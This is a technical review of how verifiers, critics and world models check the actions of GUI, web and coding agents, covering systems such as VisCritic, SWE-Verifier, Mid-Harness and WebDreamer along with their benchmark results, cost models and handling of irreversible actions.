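People judged every action in GUI-Shepherd's training data, and GPT-4o only wrote the reasons for their judgments. Human labelling was worth the expense. In a comparison of labelling methods, human labels were 98% accurate and produced a verifier that raised the agent's success rate by 3.4 points. Labels from GPT-4o with a basic prompt were 86% accurate, and the resulting verifier raised the success rate by only 0.8 points.

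On a separate test of single phone actions, using more than five candidates did not improve accuracy. The agent chose the right type of action 81.1% of the time with three candidates, 81.7% with five or eight, and 81.5% with sixteen. Ranking three candidates by the agent's own probabilities gave 80.8%, so a separate verifier added little on this test.

GUI-Shepherd worked best as a source of rewards for training. In a long task, a reward for the final outcome doesn't show which step caused a failure. Training raised the success rate on AndroidWorld from 32.8% to 37.0% with outcome rewards and to 40.5% with GUI-Shepherd's rewards. The agent trains on an emulated phone, where its mistakes do no harm, and then needs no verifier at run time.

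GUI-Shepherd judges an action from only the instruction and the current screenshot. Without the history, it may miss that the agent has already submitted an identical form, and longer tasks create more chances for this mistake.

### VisCritic's comparison of screenshots

A critic that runs after the action can compare the screen with its earlier state. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) already defined a step-level critic that does this, to remove bad steps from training data. *VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) makes the comparison while the agent is working.

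VisCritic divides both screenshots into small patches and uses the same image encoder to turn each patch into a vector. Subtracting the earlier vector from the later one gives the change Δᵢ in patch i. The critic then combines the changes, giving more weight to patches that changed more:

αᵢ = exp(‖Δᵢ‖/β) / Σⱼ exp(‖Δⱼ‖/β),  v = Σᵢ αᵢΔᵢ,

where β is a learned number that sets how strongly the weights favor the largest changes. Comparing raw pixels would give weight to any flicker or small shift in the layout. A final component combines the changes with the text of the action and the task. It estimates the probability that the action succeeded, scores progress from −1 to 1, and classifies any error, for example as a wrong target, a page error or an action with no effect.

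Qian built about 202,000 training examples from existing runs without new human labels. Some of the failure examples pair a real change on the screen with the wrong action, or an action with a screenshot from another run. Others show two nearly identical screens. The error labels agreed with human annotations in 81.4% of 500 cases.

On AndroidWorld, VisCritic achieved an F1 score of 85.2% for judging whether an action had succeeded, compared with 70.4% for the better of two text-based critics. Its F1 score for detecting actions that had no effect was 84.2%, compared with 62.7% for a text-based critic of the same design. VisCritic added only 66 milliseconds per step because it doesn't generate a written critique. HiViG does, and it increased the average time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

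VisCritic raised the success rate of an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL from 22.8% to 29.4% on WebArena and from 14.2% to 17.1% on OSWorld. With GUI-Critic-R1, which checks actions before execution, the agent reached 26.5% and 17.4%, respectively. VisCritic also led on AndroidWorld, but Qian used only 34 of its tasks and the difference was not statistically significant. After a low critic score, the agents followed a fixed routine for retrying or recovering, which Qian did not evaluate separately.

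VisCritic can also choose among actions before execution, but it then needs a world model to predict the screenshot each candidate would produce. Qian recommends checking after execution by default because the verdict is then based on the real screenshot instead of a predicted one.

### How much it helps to see the result

Wanyan and colleagues make the most direct comparison, giving GPT-4o nearly the same instructions as a critic before and after execution. It raised the success rate on AndroidWorld from 22.4% to 25.0% when used after execution but made no difference before, which the team attributes to GPT-4o's poor predictions of what an operation will do. With a different agent, the success rates were 26.4% with the critic after execution and 24.0% with it before. Each gap is about three tasks, so the evidence is suggestive at best. GUI-Critic-R1 did better than GPT-4o in either role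 without seeing a screenshot of the action's result, so training can make up for that missing information.

Bu and colleagues compared two critics with human judges on 200 steps. The critic that was given the next screenshot judged whether the action had worked, and it agreed with people 90.6% of the time. The critic without it judged whether the action was a reasonable plan, and it agreed with people 88.7% of the time. The gap is within the margin of error, and the two rates measure performance on different tasks. The people who assessed the plans hadn't seen the next screenshot either, so their agreement with the critic doesn't show that they or the critic could predict what the action would do.

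Critics still make some errors when they can see the result of an action. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) examined 65 errors by a critic and traced 41.5% of them to missing knowledge of the application. For example, the critic treated the password manager as the right place to change cookie settings. A second screenshot would have shown only that the password manager had opened.

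### When the click cannot be undone

In Qian's illustration, an agent means to click "Order" but hits "Share" beside it. VisCritic detects the unexpected pop-up, and the agent can close it and try again. If the agent had hit "Order" when it meant to click "Share", VisCritic could detect the error just as well, but the shop would already have the order.

Agents' steps should be checked promptly even when they can be repaired. Bu and colleagues placed agents in desktop tasks that had already gone wrong. Qwen3-VL-Plus succeeded 46.1% of the time at an error depth of one step, but only 33.5% at five. The tasks ran on virtual machines restored from snapshots, and the live tests of the other critics used emulators, virtual machines or test websites, so none of them measured the effects of a permanent mistake.

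Retrying risks a double payment here too, because a slow payment page may look the same before and after the click, and VisCritic might then classify the click as having had no effect.

HiViG uses both kinds of check. It examines each proposed click, and after each step it compares the two screenshots to update a summary of what the agent has achieved. With Gemini-3-Flash as the agent, checking clicks alone raised the success rate on web tasks from 30.5% to 35.1%. The summary alone raised it to 42.9%, and the two together raised it to 45.5%. Most of the improvement came from information about earlier results, which can keep an agent from placing the same order twice, though it cannot cancel a wrong order.

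## Choosing a command before running it: SWE-Verifier and Mid-Harness

A coding agent works mostly by sending commands to a terminal. One command can overwrite a source file, install a package or stop a running program, and the next command runs in the changed environment. The verifier receives each proposed command in full, but it must still predict what the command will do, which depends on files and processes it may never have been shown.

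### Looking one step ahead

Zainullina and colleagues designed their search methods for containers that are difficult to save partway through a run. CRIU, a tool for saving and restoring running Linux processes, isn't guaranteed to preserve the memory that processes share or the channels between them. Restored processes may also get new ID numbers and lose their links to the processes that started them. Without fast container snapshots, the agent can't try two commands from the same state.

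Their version of best-of-N selection for single actions is called one-step lookahead. From K sampled commands a₁, …, a_K, the agent executes

a* = argmaxₖ Q(h, aₖ),

where Q is the critic's estimate of the final reward. Despite the name, no command runs ahead of time, and the only lookahead is the critic's estimate. The team used K = 4 in its main tests. The agent then writes four commands per step instead of one, but this adds little to the bill because most of the cost of a long run comes from reading the history.

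The critic's training target includes a discount factor γ, which reduces the value of a success with each step needed to reach it. Suppose submitting a fix immediately succeeds half the time, and ten more steps of testing would raise this to 90%. With γ = 0.9, the immediate submission has a value of 0.5 and the tested one 0.31 (0.9 × 0.9¹⁰), so the critic scores skipping the tests higher. As γ approached 1, the success rate rose, runs became longer, and the agent was less likely to omit important steps such as testing or reproducing the bug.

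Choosing the highest score also favors commands the critic scores too highly. Zainullina and colleagues found that lookahead raised the critic's average scores on runs that went on to fail, and that the benefit of more candidates levelled off at K = 8. They suggest retraining the critic on such runs. The agent also solved more tasks with a larger critic, 26.8% with one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared with 21.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

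The same critic can choose among complete runs by scoring each run's final action, when nearly all the evidence is available. With five runs per task, at least one succeeded on 33.6% of tasks, and the critic's choice succeeded on 27.2%. The two methods differ in how many commands they execute. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, give the approximate costs for runs of T steps as

whole runs: N·T·(c_agent + c_env) + N·c_verifier
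single actions: T·(K·c_agent + K·c_verifier + c_env),

where c_agent is the cost of proposing an action, c_env the cost of executing it and c_verifier the cost of one judgement. Four complete runs of 50 steps execute 200 commands, while choosing among four candidates at each step executes 50.

### Advice during the run

In *When Agents Go Astray* (2025), Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues used process reward models to give software agents corrective feedback while they were still working. *Wink* (2026) describes a similar system for a coding agent. The system detects misbehavior during the run, reviews everything the agent has done so far and offers guidance on how to correct it.

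Such advice can help an agent replace a wrongly installed package, but not recover the only copy of a deleted file. *RIPPLE* (2026) instead trains the agent to recover without an outside adviser when new evidence contradicts its current hypothesis. The training gives separate credit for deciding when to reflect, what to diagnose and how to correct later actions.

### A gate and a selector

One-step lookahead samples several commands at every step, even when the agent is only listing the files in a folder. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) use one small model for two decisions: whether a proposed command needs alternatives, and which command to execute if it does. The agent proposes a command a, and the verifier gives it a score V(h, a) between 0 and 1. The gate g compares the score with a threshold τ:

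g = 1 if V(h, a) < τ, and g = 0 otherwise.

If g = 0, the agent executes a. If g = 1, it samples alternatives to form a set A, and the selector chooses

a* = argmax V(h, a′) over all a′ in A.

For example, the agent might propose submitting its work before running any tests, and the verifier might score this at 0.15. If the threshold is 0.2, the score is too low, so the agent samples alternatives. If one of them runs the relevant tests and scores 0.8, the agent executes that one.

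The verifier therefore scores every command, but the agent generates alternatives only when the score is low. In the best-performing version, each score takes two calls, one to write a checklist for the proposed command and one to judge the command against it.

### Training on replayed commands

Zou and colleagues built the training data from 500 successful runs by two strong models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on synthetic software problems. At each step of a run, they sampled five alternative commands from weaker and stronger models and discarded near-duplicates (pairs sharing at least 80% of their distinct tokens). They executed each remaining command from that point in the run and recorded its output. GPT-5.6 then read the run so far, the commands and their outputs, and wrote a predicted result, an assessment of progress, a checklist and a score for each command.

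The student model, Qwen3.5-4B, learned from 30,000 of these labels, covering 6,000 steps. It doesn't see the outputs, so it has to learn to predict them. The method uses a repeatable environment to train a verifier that can later work without one. An inexact replay during training does limited harm because it makes only one label less accurate.

A verifier can mislabel a command even after seeing its output. In one of the team's examples, the agent has to fix a function that decides whether a web address belongs to a Git or a Mercurial repository (two systems for tracking versions of code). Two candidate commands overwrite the whole file. The first writes code that treats every unrecognized address as Git, and the second writes code that rejects valid GitHub addresses. A GPT-5.6 verifier without the outputs chose the first, and one with the outputs chose the second. Only a version that also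 wrote a checklist avoided both, choosing a command that tests the two addresses in the bug report.

The team counts this as the right choice. But the agent had already tested those two addresses and confirmed the bug, so the command would have given it no new information. The command was safer than either edit, but training on labels like this could also lead a verifier to favor needless checks.

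### The cost of checking

Let x and y be the costs of reading and writing in an ordinary run. Suppose that the agent samples n candidates at a fraction c of its steps, and that rereading a history costs a fraction α of the normal price because the provider has stored it. Let β be the verifier's writing cost relative to the agent's, and let z be the fraction by which better choices shorten the run. Zou and colleagues estimate the total cost as

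C ≈ (1 − z){x[1 + αc(n − 1)] + y[1 + c(n − 1)] + c(x + βy)} + C_gate.

With x = 4, y = 1, α = 0.2, β = 2 and three candidates, an ordinary run costs 5. If the agent's own model checks every step and the run does not become shorter, the cost is 14.6, or 2.9 times as much. If a small verifier with negligible cost checks the steps instead, the total is 8.6, or 1.7 times as much. If the agent considers alternatives at only 5% of steps, the ratios fall to 1.10 and 1.04.

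Better choices can save some money by shortening runs, but not enough to cover the cost of checking every step. At these prices, runs would have to be 42% shorter to break even if the verifier were free, and 66% shorter if the agent's own model were the verifier. The largest reductions in the experiments were 17% for one agent and 19% for the other.

SWE-Verifier sampled alternatives at 3.43% of steps, which should add about 2.5% to the cost according to the formula and these example prices, but the measured increase was 9%. Those steps may have involved longer commands than usual, or the difference may be chance. Neither figure includes the cost of running the verifier, which Zou and colleagues count as free because it runs locally. But the verifier reads the history at each of the roughly 46 steps in a run, so a developer would have to pay for hardware and wait longer for each run.

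### Nine more tasks in 500

The team tested SWE-Verifier on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, with two open models as agents.

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.47% ± 1.40 | 1.00 | 72.60% ± 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Three whole runs, agent's model picks one | 75.85% ± 0.87 | 3.50 | 74.30% ± 0.58 | 4.19 |
| Three candidates at every step, agent's model picks | 75.27% ± 1.86 | 3.35 | 72.67% ± 0.90 | 3.99 |
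| Three candidates at every step, untrained Qwen3.5-4B picks | 76.40% ± 0.69 | 2.26 | 72.53% ± 0.70 | 2.03 |
| Gate and selector, untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 76.93% ± 1.21 | 1.20 | 73.60% ± 0.35 | 1.17 |
| Gate and selector, SWE-Verifier | 77.20% ± 0.87 | 1.09 | 74.27% ± 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Three whole runs, perfect choice | 82.20% | 3.00 | 80.60% | 3.00 |

With MiniMax-M2.7, SWE-Verifier added 1.73 points, or about nine tasks. The error ranges overlap. If they are standard deviations over three runs, the gain is about 1.8 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is about 2.5 times its standard error. Both gains come from the best of four versions of the verifier, and picking the best makes a gain look larger than it is. But all four versions beat the unassisted agent with both models, so a small real improvement is likely.

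The DeepSeek result is also the cleaner test, because the team applied a single threshold of 0.2 to every version without retuning it. For MiniMax, they chose each version's threshold using 202 of the same 500 tasks.

Such small gains are hard to interpret. One of the other versions, trained to give scores without a checklist, sampled alternatives at only 0.45% of steps, or about 106 steps across all 500 tasks. The agent still solved 76.93% of the tasks with it, a gain of about seven tasks. For the verifier to account for the whole gain, one in every 15 or so of those interventions would have had to turn a failed task into a solved one. This is possible if the gate finds the decisive mistakes, but the unassisted agent's results also vary by about seven tasks.

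The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger. Checking every step cost two to four times as much as using no verifier and never solved more tasks than SWE-Verifier. On the 202-task subset, the version without a checklist solved 72.28% of tasks when it intervened at 0.47% of steps, but 67.16% when it chose among candidates at every step, which was less than the 68.48% the agent solved alone.

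Zou and colleagues suggest that the training candidates were too different from the ones the verifier is given in use. The training candidates came from several models, with near-duplicates removed, while the candidates in use all come from one model and may differ only slightly. When Han and colleagues generated training runs, they requested candidates for five purposes, such as inspecting, editing or validating code. Requesting candidates this way while the agent works might give a selector clearer choices, but it could also disrupt the agent. When Zou and colleagues told MiniMax about the verifier and asked it for varied proposals, MiniMax's success rate fell to about 70%.

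A perfect choice among three whole runs would solve 82.2% of the tasks, since the agent can often solve a problem that it fails on a given attempt. SWE-Verifier closes about a quarter of the gap between a single run and that perfect choice, without a second run. MiniMax's own choice among the three runs closes only 6% of it. Zainullina and colleagues' critic closed 63% of the corresponding gap with five runs, but its agent was much weaker.

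### Checking the closing steps

A pilot study had suggested checking only some steps. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, labelled what the agent was doing at each step, and the verifier intervened in only one phase of the work. MiniMax solved 76.6% of tasks when the verifier checked only the closing steps, where the agent decides that it has finished, 76.0% when it checked every step, and 75.0% when it checked every fifth step. The closing steps were 4% of the total. Checking only those steps cost 1.29 times the baseline, excluding labelling, compared with 2.32 times for checking every step.

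Each of these figures comes from a single run through the benchmark, and 76.6% and 76.0% differ by three tasks. The pilot therefore suggests that checking only the closing steps did about as well as checking all of them, but it can't show which phase is best to check.

Closing steps matter because submitting the work ends the run, and the agent can't undo that, though it can repair almost everything else in this benchmark. Zou and colleagues describe four runs at a problem with parsing physical units. In all four, MiniMax found the right repair, regenerated a file that the repair depended on and saw its tests pass. In two of them, it then restored the old version of that file or left the new one out while tidying up, and submitted a fix that no longer worked. The command that restored the file was harmless in itself, and the agent could have regenerated the file at any point before submitting.

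### Comparing eight commands

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, study what makes choosing among commands work. Their system sits between the model and the harness, the software that executes the model's commands. At every step, it samples N commands from the same history, has a verifier choose one and sends it to the harness. As in SurfPRM, the verifier doesn't see the agent's reasons for proposing the commands.

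The main agent was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. It attempted 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite three times each, or 294 runs in total. The tasks include repairing software, processing data and setting up servers. In the first experiments, TMAX-9B also acted as the verifier, in three different ways.

A listwise verifier reads all the candidates at once and names the best. A pointwise verifier scores each candidate alone, as Web-Shepherd does with clicks. A pairwise verifier judges two at a time, as WebArbiter does. Comparing every pair among eight candidates would take 28 calls (8 × 7 / 2). Kang and colleagues reduced this to between 22 and 25 with a tournament that arranges the candidates in a ring, compares neighbors, and then compares the four leaders with each other and with the rest.

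| Comparison of eight candidates | Calls per step | Text written by the verifier per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first valid command runs | 0 | none | 49.66% |
| Listwise | 1 | 600 tokens | 51.02% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 7,000 tokens | 52.38% |
| Pairwise | 22–25 | 125,700 tokens | 54.76% |

In the pairwise version, the verifier gives each of the two commands a score from 1 to 10, and clear wins count for more than narrow ones. A comparison with scores s_A and s_B has the weight

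w = max(|s_A − s_B| / 9, 0.1),

and a candidate's final score is the weighted share of its comparisons that it wins. A command that wins one comparison by 9 to 2 and loses another by 5 to 6 has weights of 7/9 and 1/9, so its final score is 7/8.

A listwise verifier has to rank eight commands in one answer, and a pointwise verifier has to score very different commands, such as a diagnosis and a repair, on one scale. Pairwise comparison avoids both difficulties, but it succeeded in only 11 more of the 294 runs than listwise comparison did. Its gain over the unassisted agent was 4.76 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.68 to 10.20.

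Kang and colleagues then trained a copy of TMAX-9B on about 117,000 pairwise judgements by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and used the copy only as the verifier. The success rate rose from 54.76% to 57.14%, a difference of only seven runs, which could be chance. The gain over the unassisted agent is unlikely to be chance, since its interval runs from 1.36 to 12.93 percentage points.

Asking the trained verifier for five answers per comparison should have made it at least as reliable, but the success rate fell to 53.40%. This drop of 11 successful runs is as large as pairwise comparison's lead over listwise, which suggests that chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

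Much of the verifier's output may also be unnecessary. When it answered with a single letter and no reasons, the success rate was 56.12% before training and 59.18% after, and the total cost was a fifth to a quarter lower. But leaving out the reasons lowered the success rate by one to three points with both a smaller and a larger agent.

### A stronger model as the verifier

The largest gain came from having GPT-5.6 Sol itself choose the commands. With eight candidates per step and listwise comparison, TMAX-9B's success rate rose from 50.00% to 68.03%, or 53 more successful runs, a gain far too large to be chance. TMAX-9B wrote every command, so Kang and colleagues conclude that it was already proposing useful commands and that the difficulty is recognizing them.

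The gain from using GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier probably also reflects its own ability to solve the tasks. A typical run takes about 20 steps, and choosing one of eight commands at each step allows about 10¹⁸ different sequences. A verifier that can work out the solution can therefore steer a weaker agent towards it without writing any commands. With the same listwise format, TMAX-9B gained only about one point as its own verifier, so about 17 of the 18 points came from using a stronger model.

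The paper does not report how many of the same tasks GPT-5.6 Sol solves alone. If it solved many more than 68%, a developer with access to it would usually do better to make it the agent. When it only chooses commands, it generates less text but still has to read the history at every step. An organization might still prefer this arrangement if it trusts the weaker model more and wants that model to write every command.

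The gains from self-checking can't come from a stronger model's help, because each agent judges its own proposals. Agents with 4 to 27 billion parameters improved by two to five points when they compared their proposals in pairs. So did Nemotron3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on a harder set of terminal tasks. The individual results for the three TMAX models are uncertain, but all three scored higher with self-checking.

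It also probably doesn't explain most of SWE-Verifier's gain. Qwen3.5-4B is much smaller than MiniMax-M2.7, yet when used untrained as the gate and selector, it produced most of the improvement. Training it on GPT-5.6's labels added only 0.27 points with MiniMax and 0.67 with DeepSeek. A small model may be able to recognize a premature submission without being able to solve the problem.

### Mistakes inside a disposable container

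SWE-bench and TerminalBench-Lite both run in containers that the experimenters discard after each attempt, so the worst outcome is a failed task. The agent can't rewind the container during a run, and a wrong package or a broken edit stays until the agent repairs it. But the final tests check only whether the required work is done, so a command that deleted an unrelated file might not affect the score. Neither experiment measures whether a verifier prevents permanent damage.

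The verifiers' instructions do mention damage. Zou and colleagues ask for actions that are "non-destructive", with no data loss and no irreversible commands, but the verifier combines this with progress and precision in one score. If every candidate is invalid, the instruction is to pick the least harmful. Mid-Harness also always executes one of the proposals, so neither system can stop and ask someone.

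Kang and colleagues even instruct the verifier to favor changing the environment over gathering more information, so that the agent doesn't waste steps. In one task, the written rule and the worked example contradicted each other. Two of the candidate commands would have investigated the contradiction, but the verifier chose one that rewrote the program on a guess, partly because the others produced "only more observations". The guess was wrong and the run failed. In a container, this preference causes some failed runs, but on a live system it would usually be better to investigate first.

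The paper's ethics statement therefore recommends keeping restricted permissions, isolation and human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions. Adding a review step for only certain types of action could be cheap. Anthropic classified customers' tool calls and estimated that about 0.8% were irreversible. At the example prices above, sampling three candidates for only those calls and having the agent's own model choose would add about 1.5% to the cost, not counting the cost of identifying them.

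### Misjudging what a command will do

To find the trained verifier's remaining errors, Kang and colleagues compared its judgements with GPT-5.6 Sol's on 21 tasks not used in training. A third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the disagreements where the verifier was clearly wrong. Training reduced these from 3,328 to 1,810. Of those 1,810, 67.4% were about what a command or code change would do, or whether it could run as intended in the current environment. The two GPT-5.6 models may share some mistakes, so these figures measure agreement with a stronger model rather than correctness.

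Training reduced these two kinds of error by 37% and all other kinds by 58%. The other errors included repeating earlier work, overlooking a requirement and declaring the task complete too soon, which the verifier can often detect by reading the history carefully. Judging a command's effect also requires knowledge of how the programming language behaves and which files, programs and settings are present, which the history may not show.

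In one example, the agent had to leave a web server running on port 9090. One candidate command tried to shut down old copies of the server first by killing every running process whose command line contained "9090" or "main.go". But the command itself contained both strings, so it could kill itself before it started the server. The trained verifier scored it 7 out of 10 and ranked it above a simpler command, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored it 2. On a shared machine, the command would also have killed any unrelated program with either string in its command line.

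The trained verifier and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same command in 68% of states during the first four steps of a run, but in only 54% between steps 17 and 32. By then the agent has usually changed more of the environment, and the verifier has to infer the environment's current state from a longer history. Kang and colleagues suggest training verifiers on the observed results of commands, as Zou and colleagues did with their replays, or using a world model to predict what each command will do.

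## Predicting an action's result with a world model: WebDreamer and its successors

A verifier that checks a command or click before execution often misjudges what the action will do. A world model gives the verifier a prediction of the result. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that such predictions are useful for tool calls because these calls change parts of the environment that the agent cannot observe.

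At each step, the agent proposes several actions. The world model predicts the state after each one, a scoring model rates the predicted states, and the agent executes the action with the best rating:

a* = argmaxₐ score(sim(o, a)),

where o is the current page and sim is the world model. The agent then reads the real result and plans again from there. Engineers call this method model predictive control. Replanning keeps prediction errors from building up, but it can't take back an action that an earlier error made look safe.

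### WebDreamer

Gu, Zhang and colleagues introduced this procedure for web agents with WebDreamer, a system described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024). They wanted an alternative to backtracking because a search cannot undo many actions on a site like Amazon, such as placing an order or creating an account.

In WebDreamer, GPT-4o proposes actions, removes irrelevant ones and briefly describes how each remaining action would change the page. It then rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). An action's score is its average over several predictions and ratings. In one example, an agent looking for a disk could open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicked it.

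The team compared WebDreamer with Koh and colleagues' tree search on test copies of websites. On 233 VisualWebArena tasks, an agent using neither method completed 17.6%, WebDreamer 23.6% and tree search 26.2%. WebDreamer therefore achieved about 70% of tree search's gain without backtracking. On the shopping tasks, WebDreamer executed an average of 4.5 actions, the same as the unassisted agent, and took 179 seconds, while tree search executed 11.4 actions and took 786 seconds.

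WebDreamer also improved results on live websites, which the team could not reset. It raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and from 20.2% to 25.0% on the 104 tasks of Mind2Web-Live. The second gain is only five tasks and could easily be chance, but the success rate rose on all three benchmarks. As on the test copies, the scores don't reflect unwanted actions along the way.

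To test whether the predictions mattered, Gu and colleagues had the scoring model rate the proposed actions directly. This helped a little, but much less than rating predicted results.

Dreamer-7B is a smaller world model trained on 3.1 million interactions that a program collected by clicking and typing at random on public websites. Its success rates were within two points of GPT-4o's on all three benchmarks. But random clicking rarely completes a purchase or closes an account, so the training data probably contain few of the actions whose results matter most.

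### Looking further ahead with R-WoM

WebDreamer predicted only one step ahead in the main tests because looking two or three steps ahead made it less effective. To look further, the model also has to generate the agent's next action, and it tended to generate actions that suited the task but were not available on the predicted page. Every candidate action then seemed to lead to success, so the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones.

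*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured how this ability declines. Given a page and an action, three models chose the real next page over a similar one 77% to 86% of the time. Even at 86% accuracy per step, with independent errors, a three-step prediction would be entirely correct only 64% of the time. When the models wrote complete plans, only 50% to 65% of the plans agreed with the software's documentation. Giving the models the relevant documentation raised agreement to between 85% and 95%, though this test had only 40 samples.

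R-WoM, short for retrieval-augmented world model, looks up tutorials before predicting. A language model turns the task into a clearer search query, so that "Fork ChatGPT" becomes a question about copying a repository in GitLab. The system searches more than 30,000 passages from manuals and how-to guides, and the language model sorts the results by relevance. The world model reads the best passages and predicts several steps ahead in a single chain of reasoning. It then ranks the candidate actions against each other, because scoring each one separately may not distinguish between several plausible futures.

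In one task, an agent has to insert a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. Without a tutorial, the agent loses that position and gets stuck, but with one it uses the "Insert Image" command and keeps the position.

Mei and colleagues tested R-WoM on about 85 OSWorld tasks and 113 WebArena tasks for which they could find tutorials.

| Model and benchmark | Agent alone | Agent with tutorials | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
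|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, WebArena | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OSWorld | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, WebArena | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |

WebDreamer's success rate declined when it predicted more than two steps ahead, while R-WoM's peaked at about three steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld, R-WoM processed 2.3 times as much text as the agent alone, compared with about seven times as much for WebDreamer. A version that skips prediction when the agent has only one real option processed 9% more text than the agent alone and kept most of the improvement.

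### Real screenshots in place of predictions

Mei and colleagues did not test a version in which the judge, the model that chooses between candidates, had the tutorials but no predictions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran this comparison on 360 OSWorld tasks. They also replaced the predictions with real screenshots of each candidate's result, which they got by saving the virtual machine, executing the candidate, recording the screen and resetting the machine.

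The table shows success rates for Qwen3-VL-32B with up to 50 steps per task. In the right-hand column, both the agent and the judge have a tutorial.

| What the judge sees | Without tutorials | With tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, agent acts alone | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| Three candidate actions | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Also a text prediction, one step ahead | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Also a text prediction, two steps ahead | 49.4% | 51.5% |
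| Also the real screen, one step ahead | 46.8% | 57.5% |
| Also the real screens, two steps ahead | 50.6% | 57.7% |

When the judge had a tutorial, text predictions lowered the success rate and real screenshots made almost no difference. R-WoM's advantage therefore probably came from giving the judge tutorials. Without tutorials, real screenshots from two steps ahead raised the success rate by about three points, so looking further ahead can help when the prediction is right.

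These results are hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that WebDreamer's predictions were essential. When Nguyen and colleagues ran WebDreamer without tutorials, it did no better than a judge with no predictions. Their newer judge may be able to infer what most clicks do without a written prediction, while GPT-4o may have needed one. The two teams also used different tasks, so the cause of the discrepancy is uncertain.

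Nguyen and colleagues had a Gemini model classify 2,116 failed runs in which the judge had seen real future screenshots. The most common problem was that the agent and judge could not tell whether the task was complete. The second most common was that the judge misread progress and often repeated an action that had already failed. A judge that can't recognize a completed payment on a real screen is unlikely to recognize one in a prediction. However, all the models tested were from the Qwen family, and none had been trained to compare futures.

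### Agents that decide when to simulate

WebDreamer's software requests predictions automatically. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to request them. At each turn, the agent could try an action in a world model or execute it for real. In two puzzle games, a navigation task and a robot task, the world model was a clone of the environment, so its results were accurate. Nine models served as the agent, and each attempted the tasks with the world model, without it, and with instructions to simulate every action first.

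Most of the agents made little use of the tool. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks and GPT-4o in 18%, although Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost all. Access to the tool lowered the average success rate of six models, raised it slightly for two and left one unchanged. The largest drop was Llama-4-Maverick's, from 35% to 27%. Requiring the agents to simulate lowered success rates further.

Some agents misread the simulated results, while others kept revising their plans without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favored. If their understanding of the situation was wrong, a plausible result could make them more confident in the mistake. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating and comparing several alternatives, which WebDreamer's fixed procedure already does.

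Agents that consulted the world model more often had lower success rates, but this doesn't prove that consulting it did harm, since harder tasks probably prompt more simulation. On FrozenLake, a game in which the agent has to reach a target without falling into a hole, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% with the world model, so simulation can help a capable agent avoid an obvious permanent mistake.

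Accurate simulation is harder for tool calls, whose results often depend on private data. In *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026), agents planned whole sequences of calls with a world model and then executed them without revision. On 24 tasks, all of their calls ran successfully, compared with 77.7% for an ordinary agent that responded to each real result. But they scored only 31% to 39% on fulfilling the task, compared with 46.8% for the ordinary agent. A simulated lookup can return a realistic order number but not the customer's actual one, so an agent planning a refund has to stop and read the real record.

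### Choosing, screening and checking

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes simulators from verifiers. A simulator generates possible futures to help the agent choose an action, sometimes looking many steps ahead in a search tree. A verifier screens actions the agent has already proposed. It may accept or reject a single action, rank several, or send them all back for revision.

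The boundary between simulators and verifiers is not sharp. The survey classifies WebDreamer as a simulator and *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) as a verifier, although both predict the result of each candidate action and choose the best one. In an example from *Computer-Using World Model*, an agent has to add a password to an Excel workbook, and the predicted screens lead it to click "Protect Workbook" instead of "Title". VisCritic can use predicted screenshots in the same way.

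The ability to reject every candidate matters more when actions are permanent. WebDreamer executes the highest-scoring action even if all the scores are low. WAC returns the candidates to the agent with reasons when its judge isn't confident in any of them.

Either kind of system can fail if its prediction leaves out a side effect. Li and colleagues cite research on company software in which language models often failed to predict side effects that spread through parts of the system they couldn't see. The predicted page after a refund might correctly show "Refund issued" but omit that the refund also cancelled a replacement parcel.

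A predicted screen can also be used to check the real one after the action. A login screen is normal after a tap on "Sign in" but suspicious after a tap on "View order". In *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the next screen as a list of numbers ẑ. They compare ẑ with z, the encoding of the screen that appears, using the score 1 − cos(ẑ, z), which is higher when they differ more. They tested 222 login screens, each once after the right action and once after an unrelated one. The score was higher after the unrelated action for 219 of them, and each check took 17 milliseconds. They created the mismatches by swapping screenshots, so real attacks may be harder to detect. Although the check comes too late to prevent the tap, it can stop the agent before it types a password.

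### Permanent losses hidden in an average

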